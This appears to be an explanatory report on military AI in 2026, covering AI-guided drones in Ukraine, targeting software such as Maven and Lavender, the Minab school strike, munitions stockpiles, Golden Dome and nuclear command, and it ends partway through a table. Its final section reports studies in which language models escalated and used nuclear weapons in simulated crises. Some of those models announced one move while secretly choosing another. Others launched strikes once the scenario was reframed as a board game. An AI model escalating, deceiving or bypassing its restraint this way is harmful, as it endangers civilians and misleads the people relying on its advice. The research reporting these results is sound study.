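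China banned the sale of important drone components to Ukraine. Russia's V2U drone contains Chinese motors and batteries and an American Nvidia processor on a Chinese circuit board, but China supplied less than 9 per cent of the AI-related components found in Russian drones. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* describes an existing exchange of military knowledge among Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. North Korean troops have also fought for Russia, so some of their officers have seen drone warfare at first hand.

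Knowledge of drone warfare can spread beyond governments. Ukrainian counterintelligence has investigated reports that members of Latin American drug cartels joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly FPV drones. But cartel drone attacks in Mexico had been rising since 2020, before the full-scale invasion. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* finds that human skill has spread so far, with no sign yet that military AI has.

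### Ukraine or China as the reason for new spending

President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said in September 2026 that internal Russian documents showed plans to spend about $12 billion on jet-powered drones and similar weapons in 2027. Zelenskyy has a reason to publicise a high figure because he needs foreign help with air defence. If the figure is right, Russia plans to spend four times as much on these weapons as the Senate committee's bill adds for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group. The war accounts for much of Europe's new military spending.

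The war in Ukraine showed American officials which weapons to buy, and China remains the main reason the United States wants so many. Without the war, the Pentagon would probably still be buying autonomous aircraft and boats for the Pacific, but it would have more trouble persuading Congress that it needs millions of small attack drones.

Private investors have put little of their money into Ukraine. Its defence technology companies attracted about $129 million in 2025, with the largest deals in AI and software, according to KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026). That is little more than 1 per cent of the $9.6 billion that defence technology companies raised that year, though Ukraine's true total is probably higher because some deals are secret. The war provides much of the evidence that AI-guided drones work, but investors expect to earn most of their money from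 richer governments preparing for other wars.

Some of those governments may wrongly conclude that the first country to build software for coordinating autonomous weapons will gain an advantage like that of building the first nuclear weapon. Bondar and Mande make this comparison, but the war gives little support for it. Even Russian military writers concede that Delta is better than anything their own army has, yet Ukraine has not won. Jamming, fibre-optic cable and interceptors each helped for a while before the other side found a way to counter them. An army that can keep changing its drones may be better prepared than one that buys millions of the current model.

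## AI targeting in Gaza and Iran and the demand for munitions

In Ukraine, software mostly helps a drone reach a target that its pilot has already chosen. Israel and the United States also use software to find targets. Their air forces can hit more targets in a day than their analysts used to be able to find, and the software has narrowed that gap. Critics fear that officers now have too little time to protect civilians, and that faster targeting uses up missiles and so increases demand for them.

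### From sensor data to a list of targets

Palantir's Maven Smart System is the best documented of these systems. In 2024 the American command for the Middle East fed it from 179 sources of data, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. A target goes through roughly five steps:

1. Image-recognition models search drone video and satellite pictures and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like, say, a missile launcher. An analyst confirms or corrects the label.
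2. The software places the object on a map with radar tracks, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces.
3. It sorts possible targets by type and importance.
4. It proposes aircraft or missiles for each target, comparing their distance, fuel needs and time to strike.
5. An officer approves the strike and orders it from the same screen. The software then takes in damage reports and updates the list.

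The analyst in step 1 only has to decide whether the picture shows a launcher, while the officer in step 5 has to decide whether an attack is lawful and worthwhile. A launcher is recognisable from the air, but a school can look much like a barracks, so the officer often relies on the building's entry in an intelligence database.

Palantir added Anthropic's Claude to Maven in late 2024. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how commanders can ask for a list of radar stations or senior officers, ranked by importance. An unnamed intelligence official credited language models with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold increase from image recognition, but nobody has published the measurements. Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 provide better evidence. In them, about 20 people using Maven matched the work of a targeting team that had more than 2,000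 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel went to war in Gaza after Hamas killed about 1,200 people and took some 250 hostages on 7 October 2023. The Israeli military acknowledges using Gospel, which recommends buildings and other sites to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that the army's AI-assisted targeting directorate had produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 war in Gaza, up from 50 a year. By its own count, the military struck 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the 2023 war, or about 430 a day.

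The 2021 campaign did not deter Hamas from attacking two years later, even though Israeli officers had advertised it as the first war fought with AI.

Most of what outsiders know about Lavender, which marks people instead of buildings, comes from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, whose account the journalist Yuval Abraham published in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* in April 2024. They said that Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they resembled known militants, and that at one stage it had marked 37,000 people. The army checked a sample of several hundred names, found that about 90 per cent were linked to militant groups, and allowed officers to rely on the list. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

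If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no real link to a militant group. One officer could approve the whole list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Checking that the target is male would catch women the system had marked by mistake, but hardly any of the wrongly marked men. The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, so these figures are not a count of deaths.

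The Israeli military denied using any AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and check that attacking it would be lawful. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since a database can store scores that another program has calculated. But in early 2023 an officer in Israel's signals intelligence unit had told a conference that the unit used machine learning to find unknown Hamas members based on known ones, which is hard to reconcile with the denial.

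The officers also said that early in the war they were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant. This claim is well supported, because in December 2024 the *New York Times* reported a similar limit of 20, and the military acknowledged that it had changed its rules after 7 October. The 37,000 names, the 10 per cent error rate and the 20-second approvals still come only from the unnamed officers.

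### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, that day. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day, with over 1,000 struck in the first 24 hours. A ceasefire then paused the campaign, but the two sides still exchanged fire at times through the autumn.

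Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, credited Maven with helping to conduct the strikes on all 13,000 targets, as reported in Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI*. At one point, users of the department's language models used about 20 billion tokens, or pieces of text, in a day. The Pentagon would not give examples of what users did with the models. It has not disclosed how many targets Maven found first, or how long officers spent on each target.

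The pace alone does not prove that the review was careless. One officer approving all the targets around the clock would have had about four minutes for each, but twenty officers sharing the work would have had 84 minutes. Some of the targets had also probably been on file for years.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, while Iranian state media reported higher numbers. The school had once been part of a military base, and American records still listed it as one.

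Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that military analysts had concluded within a week that the United States was responsible for the Minab school strike. The Trump administration has not directly accepted responsibility. Cohen's sources also said that senior commanders, for the sake of "expediency", had bypassed warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, the warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

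The UN mission concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. It called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence", according to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), published by Antiwar.com, which opposes American military interventions. The mission made a similar finding about a strike on a sports hall in Lamerd that killed 22 people. The US military denies carrying out the Lamerd strike, and the White House rejected the whole report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The mission also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity for killing and torturing its own people.

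The role of AI at Minab is less certain. Officials told the *New York Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. But Bloomberg later reported, citing people involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry, that Maven had included the school among its recommended targets and that some staff had trusted the recommendations too much. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises the Bloomberg report.

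Both accounts could be true. People had failed to correct an old record, and the software then passed it on as a recommendation.

### Does better information spare civilians?

People killed civilians by mistake long before they had targeting software. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, mistaking it for an attacking aircraft, and killed 290 people. Stanley argues that people and machines can catch each other's mistakes. Drew Cukor, the first director of Project Maven, said that analysts once spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software gathers the data, analysts have much more time to check who is in a building.

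Suppose a team has 100 working hours a day and each target takes 10 hours, with 18 minutes spent on analysis and the rest on gathering information. The team can process 10 targets a day. If software cuts the gathering to 12 minutes, the team can either process the same 10 targets and spend almost 10 hours analysing each, or keep the analysis at 18 minutes and process 200. If 1 per cent of targets are mistakes, processing 200 raises the average from one mistake every ten days to two a day. The software could therefore make a war safer or more dangerous for civilians, depending on how commanders use the time it saves.

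In Iran, commanders appear to have used AI targeting in large part to strike more targets. Bloomberg reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the Minab school before the strike, and linked their absence to staff cuts. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on protecting civilians, said that armed forces rarely ask for tools to prevent civilian harm and so do not get them. He also thought it mattered more whether anyone checked the results afterwards than whether a person or a machine had made the decision (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

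By early July the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. An official said an independent inquiry was meant to replace the review, but the Pentagon has not released that inquiry. Stanley's argument is reasonable, but nobody has published the figures that would support it, such as civilian deaths per strike with and without the software.

A better target list may also fail to protect civilians when an army has more targets than precise weapons, because it may use its least accurate bombs on the least important targets. The officers who described Lavender said that the army preferred unguided bombs for junior militants because guided ones were expensive and in short supply. American intelligence agencies estimated in December 2023 that 40 to 45 per cent of the air-to-ground munitions Israel had used in Gaza were unguided.

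### Faster lists and emptier stockpiles

The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition* argues that if targeting software lets armed forces find and re-examine targets faster, planners will want more missiles to hit them with. Its author, Nimra Javed, concedes that there is no evidence so far that the software has increased demand.

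Suppose an air force can deliver 400 weapons a day but finds only 100 targets, and uses one weapon on each. A stock of 12,000 weapons lasts 120 days. If software finds 500 targets a day, the air force can use all 400 weapons a day, and the stock lasts 30 days. A planner preparing for a 60-day war would then want 24,000 weapons instead of 6,000.

If the enemy has only 6,000 sites worth attacking, faster targeting uses the same number of weapons in less time. The total rises only if commanders keep adding less important targets. In July Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. The war continued, which suggests that striking a long list of targets is not enough to end a war.

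The war certainly used up a great deal. The Pentagon's inspector general confirmed a munitions shortfall and estimated that $22.3 billion of the $33.4 billion the war had cost by 30 June went on munitions, according to Al-Monitor's *US military confirms Iran war has led to munitions shortfall* (2026). CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* estimates the share of the main missile stocks that the United States used:

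| Missile | Main purpose | Share of initial stock used |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Shooting down missiles and aircraft | About half |
| THAAD | Shooting down ballistic missiles | About half |
| Precision Strike Missile | Attacking ground targets | About half |
| Standard Missiles | Mostly shooting down missiles and aircraft | About a third |
| JASSM | Attacking ground targets | About a third |
| Tomahawk | Attacking ground targets | About a third |

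Targeting software might explain some of the spending on missiles that attack ground targets. It cannot explain much of the demand for Patriot, THAAD and Standard interceptors, because their use depends on how many missiles and drones Iran launches. If faster strikes destroyed Iranian launchers before they could fire, the software may even have reduced the number of interceptors needed.

The United States also began with small stocks. The Navy had bought an average of 86 Tomahawks a year for a decade and then fired more than 1,000 at Iran, according to *America's missile stockpiles will take years to rebuild after Iran* (John, 2026). Replacing 1,000 at the old rate would take almost 12 years. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute, blamed weapons that are "exquisite, expensive, and hard to produce". Heavy bombing also does not require AI.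 American-led forces used about 29,200 munitions in the first month of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Most were bombs, which are much easier to replace than Tomahawks.

### From empty stockpiles to standing orders

Analysts soon presented the shortage as a gap in deterrence. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* describes a "window of vulnerability" in the western Pacific, a phrase American critics also used about Soviet missiles in the late 1970s. The United States created the current shortage by firing its missiles at Iran. This shortage is easier to verify than the supposed missile gap was, because the Pentagon is counting its own weapons rather than estimating what the Soviet Union was building.

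Analysts disagree about how dangerous the shortage is. Park (2026), in *Munition Inventories*, found in November that a few stocks were critically short while others were in good shape. Seck (2026), in *Navy Munitions Inventories Never Dipped Below Warning Thresholds During Epic Fury*, reported that Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the Navy, said its stocks had never fallen to the levels that trigger special restrictions. The shortage would lead China to attack only if China knew about it, believed that it mattered and wanted to attack before it ended. American intelligence found in March that China had no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027, but much of the depletion came after that.

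The shortage has helped justify larger and more regular orders. The Senate Appropriations Committee's defence bill for 2027 includes $47.2 billion for munitions, of which $40.6 billion is for new multiyear contracts covering nine types. Only three of the nine types mainly attack ground targets: the Tomahawk, the Precision Strike Missile and a guided artillery rocket. Five are interceptors and one is an air-to-air missile.

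The Senate Appropriations Committee said in explaining the bill that operations in 2026 had exposed the "insufficient depth" of American stocks and the limits of the factories that fill them. It wanted to deter adversaries and give manufacturers demand steady enough to justify investing in new production. It did not list targeting software among its reasons. The administration had asked for $43.4 billion in one-time money to start multiyear munitions contracts. The committee moved such contracts into the regular budget, as it had with the extra drone money, so the orders may continue after the shortage ends.

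Lockheed Martin makes four of the nine munitions and RTX makes the other five, so the orders would mostly benefit these older contractors rather than Palantir. Their case for the orders depended on the war and the thin stockpiles, not on Maven.

### What became normal after each war

Israel set up its targeting directorate in 2019, so this part of its doctrine predated the war in Gaza. In November 2023 the military boasted on its website of a "target factory" that worked around the clock, but after the reports about Lavender, spokespeople stressed that such systems were merely tools for analysts. In January 2025 the defence ministry created a new administration for AI and autonomy. The same month it ordered about $275 million worth of heavy bombs and raw materials from Elbit, an Israeli company, to reduce its reliance on foreign suppliers. The US decision to hold back a shipment of heavy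 bombs the previous May explains that order better than AI does.

Maven now shows all four signs of normalisation. Nine days after the war with Iran began, deputy defence secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven be given a permanent place in the budget. The Pentagon had used it for years, but Feinberg could not yet have known how well it had worked in Iran or what had gone wrong at Minab. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system for managing battles. Feinberg's memo also made AI-enabled decision-making the "cornerstone" of the Pentagon's plan to connect its forces. In May the Pentagon signed agreements to put the systems of seven AI companies on its classified networks. No treaty or American statute forbids targeting software.

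American officials and suppliers have been less cautious than Israel's spokespeople. Stanley called Maven "revolutionary", and Shyam Sankar of Palantir predicted that people would remember Iran as the first large combat operation "really driven" by AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). Cooper did promise in a post that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to a study of these systems by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University. Neither the United States nor Israel has published a minimum time for making those decisions.

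## AI, missile defence and nuclear forces

Software that can find missile launchers in satellite pictures works the same way whether the missiles carry conventional or nuclear warheads. The argument for deterrence is strongest for nuclear weapons, because any government that used them against another nuclear power would risk losing its own cities. A failure of nuclear deterrence would also do the most harm, since a large nuclear war could kill tens of millions of people in a day.

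### Secure retaliation

A state has secure retaliation, or a second-strike capability, if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to do unacceptable damage in return. This removes the main reason to attack first and helps a government stay calm in a crisis. Leaders who trust their hidden submarines to survive can wait to learn whether a warning is real. If they expected to lose their missiles on the ground, they would have a reason to fire them while they could.

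AI could weaken a country's ability to retaliate after a first strike by helping the attacker find hidden missiles and submarines and shoot down whatever the victim fires back, and by leaving leaders less time to decide. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss these dangers in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), as part of a larger argument against racing to build AI more capable than people. They add that fear of a disarming attack could make governments quick to fire in a crisis, even if no such attack would work.

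Suppose a country has 300 warheads and expects 20 per cent of them to survive a first strike. If the attacker has no missile defence, 60 reach their targets, and suppose the country thinks 60 is enough to deter. The number that arrive is

warheads × share that survives × share that gets past the defence

| Attacker's capabilities | Survive | Get past the defence | Arrive, out of 300 | Arsenal needed for 60 to arrive |
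|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20% | 100% | 60 | 300 |
| Defence that stops half | 20% | 50% | 30 | 600 |
| The same defence and better tracking | 10% | 50% | 15 | 1,200 |

The defence in this example would fail badly against a full attack, letting through 150 of 300 warheads, but it looks much more useful against the 60 left after a first strike. A rival therefore has reason to see even an imperfect defence as part of a plan to attack first, whatever its owner intends.

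The table assumes that new warheads are as vulnerable as the old ones. If the country put them on submarines, where 80 per cent might survive, it would need only 75 more to offset the defence, instead of 300. The table also assumes that the defence stops a fixed percentage of warheads, but real defences run out of interceptors. Against a defence that could stop at most 30 warheads, the country would need an arsenal of 450. A government that decided 30 arriving warheads were enough would not need to build any more.

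The most important assumption is that the country waits for the attack to land before it retaliates. If it launched all its missiles on warning of an attack, 150 warheads would get past the defence without the country building any more. Launching on warning is the cheapest way to counter missile defence, but also the most dangerous, because the warning may be false.

### Finding missiles and submarines

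Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, thinks nuclear forces are already becoming harder to hide. *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (Bracken, 2026) argues that AI can now combine hacked phones, drones, computer vision and sensors in space to track targets that survive by moving. Bracken compares this to car insurers' phone apps, which learn a customer's habits well enough to tell whether a parent or a teenager is driving. A military could similarly learn a missile unit's habits and notice when it leaves its base.

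To destroy mobile launchers, an attacker has to keep watching nearly all of them at once, almost until impact, because they can move after they are found. An intercontinental missile takes half an hour to arrive. In that time, a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could get anywhere within an area of about 1,250 square kilometres, though roads and terrain narrow this down.

An attacker faces the same problem with submarines. If a country has five at sea and the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of tracking each, the chance of tracking all five is only 59 per cent, assuming one success does not make the next more likely. A single missed submarine could destroy many cities. Britain and France are less protected because they normally keep only one or two submarines on patrol.

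During the Cold War, the United States tracked many Soviet submarines with microphones on the seabed. The Soviet Union responded with quieter submarines and longer-range missiles, which let the submarines stay close to home. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to defeat better tracking too, even if the tracker is far more intelligent than people.

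Fearon is probably right that no attacker could be confident of finding everything, and this should be enough to deter a sensible government. But the country hiding its nuclear forces also has to be confident of this, and it cannot know how well its rival's software works. It may prepare to launch earlier because of a capability its rival does not have.

Tracking could also cause trouble in a conventional war if software sends drones or missiles against a target that turns out to support nuclear forces. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that India attacked such infrastructure in its 2025 war with Pakistan. Indian officers denied striking a nuclear site. But one of the air bases India hit is close to the headquarters that oversees Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, so Pakistani leaders had to judge quickly what the attack was for.

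### Golden Dome's design

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a missile defence for the whole United States, now called Golden Dome. The existing system has 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, which earlier administrations built to stop a small attack from a country such as North Korea. Trump's order also covers attacks by "peer" rivals, which in practice means Russia and China. Both have been able to destroy American cities for decades, and North Korea has tested missiles that could reach those cities.

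The Washington Examiner's *Golden Dome estimated to cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years* (2026) describes a layered system with sensors on the ground, in the air and in space. The newest part would be interceptors in orbit, which would hit a missile while its engine was still burning, when it is easiest to see and has not yet released its warheads and decoys. This stage lasts only three to five minutes, so an interceptor has to be close by at launch. Because satellites in low orbit constantly circle the Earth, most of the interceptors would be too far away at any given moment to reach the missile in time.

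The government has published little about the AI in Golden Dome, but having only three to five minutes to respond suggests that software would have to combine the sensor data, tell warheads from decoys and assign an interceptor to each target. A person could at most approve the software's plan in that time or set rules for it beforehand. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already exempts supervised missile defences from senior review for this reason. Reuters reported in April 2025 that SpaceX, Palantir and Anduril were leading candidates to build important parts of the system.

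### What it would cost and who would pay

Trump first put the cost of the Golden Dome missile defence system at $175 billion, and officials later raised this to $185 billion. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system with the capabilities Trump had ordered would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. More than $1 trillion of this was for acquisition, and interceptors in space accounted for about 70 per cent of the acquisition cost.

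Golden Dome's space layer would need 7,800 satellites at $22 million each, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*. The total, about $172 billion, is nearly all of Trump's original budget. Because the satellites would last five years, the government would also have to buy almost 1,600 replacements every year, for about $34 billion.

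TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome* reports that this fleet could engage only ten targets at once, which works out to 780 satellites, or about $17 billion, per missile. If the cost rises in proportion, defending against each additional missile would cost the United States another $17 billion, far more than a rival would spend to build it. Ground-based interceptors would add to the defence, but WOGX's *Trump's Golden Dome would cost over $1 trillion, CBO projects* reports that the budget office still expected a full-scale Russian or Chinese attack to overwhelm it. The office designed its hypothetical system to counter everything a country like North Korea could fire, or a small attack by Russia or China.

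General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, objects that outside cost estimates are for a different system from the one he is building. The budget office partly agrees. Michigan Public's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) quotes the office calling its $1.2 trillion estimate "one illustrative approach", and Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that the office could not price the real design because the administration had not published one. Guetlein could stay within $185 billion by building much less than Trump ordered. The first phase looks modest. According to Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout*, it is meant to deter a strike on American leaders and a limited attack by a rogue state.

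Congress has approved about $24 billion for Golden Dome. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for $17.5 billion, according to Responsible Statecraft's *CBO*, and the Senate Appropriations Committee put $9.4 billion in its bill. The committee moved this money from a one-time request into the regular budget, as it did with drones and munitions. In August 2026 the programme's leader warned that there would be no Golden Dome unless Congress gave it priority (Novelly, *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*, 2026). By November the programme was running on money left from the 2026 reconciliation bill, which its deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said had kept it on track (DefenseScoop, *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues*, 2026). The war with Iran could slow the programme, because the Pentagon must first replace Patriot and THAAD interceptors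 and radars, according to Army Times (2026).

Senator Jeff Merkley, the Democrat who requested the estimate, called the project "a massive giveaway to defense contractors" in his office's *CBO Tells Merkley*. Golden Dome is meant to stop real missiles, but a fleet that wears out every five years would give its makers repeat orders for as long as the shield existed. A government that had spent $172 billion on the first fleet would also find it hard to cancel the next.

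### Chinese and Russian reactions

The reactions most clearly linked to Golden Dome are diplomatic. In May 2025 China and Russia condemned the project as destabilising in a joint statement, and later that month China's foreign ministry urged the United States to abandon it. The Kremlin's spokesman was milder, calling it a sovereign matter for the United States, but said Russia and the United States would need to talk about strategic stability.

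Most of the weapons that people cite as responses to Golden Dome came before it. Commercial satellite images showed China building about 300 new missile silos in 2021. That year the Pentagon forecast that China would have at least 1,000 warheads by 2030. In December 2025, almost a year after Trump ordered Golden Dome, it still expected a little over 1,000. If Golden Dome had already made China speed up, the forecast should have risen, though a year may be too short for a change to show.

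Russia tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo in October 2025. President Putin had announced both in 2018, when he said Russia had built its new weapons because the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and then deployed missile defences.

The Russian weapons may well have been a response to missile defence, though not to Golden Dome. American officials now cite new Russian and Chinese missiles that can fly around existing defences as a reason to build better ones. Each side is partly right when it says the other's weapons led to its own.

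The worked example suggests that Russia has little to fear from the planned system. If 60 single-warhead missiles survived a first strike and a space layer stopped ten, 50 warheads would still arrive, and Russia's arsenal is many times larger than the one in the example. China has more reason to worry because it has far fewer warheads. Its planners also have to prepare for the shield the United States might have in 2040, when missiles they order today will still be in service. An American promise that the first phase is only for rogue states does not cover what might be built later.

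### The end of New START

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. The treaty allowed one extension, which the two governments used in 2021, and it expired on 5 February 2026. China was never a party.

Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did too. He also warned that American plans to put interceptors in space could undo this restraint. Trump said the offer sounded like a good idea, but on the day the treaty expired he called for a new, modernised one instead. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said the next week that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. This mutual restraint has no legal force, and either side can end it without notice.

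Both countries could expand quickly by putting more warheads on missiles they already have, including the American Minuteman IIIs that now carry one each. Kimball wrote in September that the United States, China and Russia were seeking to improve their arsenals, partly by deploying more long-range weapons.

The loss of information may matter as much as the loss of the limit. New START let each side inspect the other's bases 18 times a year and required regular exchanges of data. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, about three years before the limit ended. American analysts can count silos and submarines by satellite, but not the warheads inside a missile, so they again have to estimate part of a Russian force they could once check.

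Golden Dome makes it harder to negotiate a replacement treaty limiting nuclear warheads. A country that expects to face a growing missile shield wants to be free to build more warheads, which such a treaty would forbid. The United States and the Soviet Union addressed this problem in 1972 by limiting missile defences and offensive missile launchers together. Trump's order to defend the whole country would be hard to reconcile with a similar bargain.

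### What machines do in nuclear command

Governments keep most details of nuclear command secret, but the outline is public. American satellites detect the heat of a missile launch, computers estimate where the missile is going, and officers compare the result with radar before advising the president. In an attack by intercontinental missiles, the president might have about ten minutes to decide how to respond. General Anthony Cotton, then head of the command that runs American nuclear forces, said in 2024 that AI would help leaders make decisions but must never make them for them. Kimball describes the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to add AI to these systems to process more information faster.

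The Soviet Union went furthest towards automatic launch. Its Perimeter system, often called the "dead hand", could send out launch orders if sensors detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership had failed. According to most accounts, a small crew in a bunker would still have had to act. Rendall and colleagues cite Perimeter as a precedent and think automating nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

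Warning systems have failed before. In November 1979 American computers showed a large Soviet attack because someone had loaded data from a training exercise. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system identified sunlight on clouds as American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm. He later said that five missiles seemed too few for a real attack. His decision is often cited, with good reason, as an argument for keeping people in charge, although with better software he might not have had to make it.

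### Promises of human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except North Korea and Israel, have said in some form that people will control the use of nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the statements, which differ in what they cover.

| State | What it said | What this covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Human control of "actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Launch, and some of the information behind it |
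| United States and China, 2024 | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision only |
| India, 2026 | Nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" | The decision only |
| Russia, 2026 | Human judgement plays "a decisive role" | Unclear |
| Pakistan | Supports human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons | The decision only |

The Trump administration repeated the 2022 commitment in May 2026, including the word "informing", which is the only wording that clearly covers more than the launch decision. Even so, an officer who reads out a software-generated warning arguably counts as a human in the loop. The states have not agreed on definitions and are not negotiating any.

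A promise that humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons does not cover much of what determines that decision, such as the reliability of warnings. Suppose that on each day of a crisis there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a rival attacks. A warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of quiet days. Over 100,000 days it would detect 99 of 100 attacks and give 999 false alarms, so only 9 per cent of alarms would be real. A president who retaliated on the alarm alone would probably start a nuclear war by mistake, even though a human had made the decision.

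Using AI to advise leaders raises similar problems. Kimball warns that leaders under stress may trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement, a tendency known as automation bias, and that software may offer a list of responses that omits a more creative solution. A president can reject every option on the list, but ten minutes leaves little time to think of another. Kimball proposes a binding commitment to human control and technical talks on "firebreaks" that would prevent AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. He also wants nuclear states to stop planning for prompt retaliation, which would do more than the other two proposals to give a president time to question the software's advice.

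### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how language models behave as leaders or advisers in simulated nuclear crises. The practical concern is that officers already use such models to draft plans and suggest courses of action. None of the researchers proposes giving a model control of nuclear weapons.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) started most of the discussion but is now dated. In its simulations, one model played eight countries at once over 14 days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to a nuclear strike. All five models tended to build up their forces, even in a scenario that began without a conflict. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them rarely. A version of GPT-4 without safety training used them often,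 and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the neutral scenario with a small model and found that simple changes made it escalate much less. Telling the model to write down ways to reduce risk before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent. Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to keep language models out of national security work were premature. But they tested only one model and did not measure whether the countries that escalated less still protected their interests.

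For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller ones for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of games. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed off only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

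Of the models, GPT-5.2 changed its behaviour most when games had a deadline. Without a deadline, it was cautious and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won three quarters of them. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different plots, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. All-out nuclear war happened three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme move, but a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum.

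Payne's scoring helps to explain the models' violence, because it rewarded aggressive play. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, nuclear weapons worked well against conventional forces, and a large enough lead won the game. Unlike the models, real leaders would also have to live in their country after the war.

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) made a nuclear launch the winning move. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, so the experiment tested moral restraint and had little to do with deterrence. Five of the nine models launched in most or nearly all runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of evenly balanced games in English but only 17 per cent in Japanese, with otherwise identical instructions. Touchent presented the problem as a board game because some models refused to answer when asked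 directly.

In the largest test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied which real country the model was advising, and asked every question five times. The models threatened to use nuclear weapons in 8 to 22 per cent of their answers about escalation but almost never used them. They chose a threat or a strike about 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. All five answers to the same question agreed only 43 per cent of the time.

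| Study | Models | Size | Use of nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 5 | 150 simulations | 0 to 0.2% of actions; about 7% without safety training |
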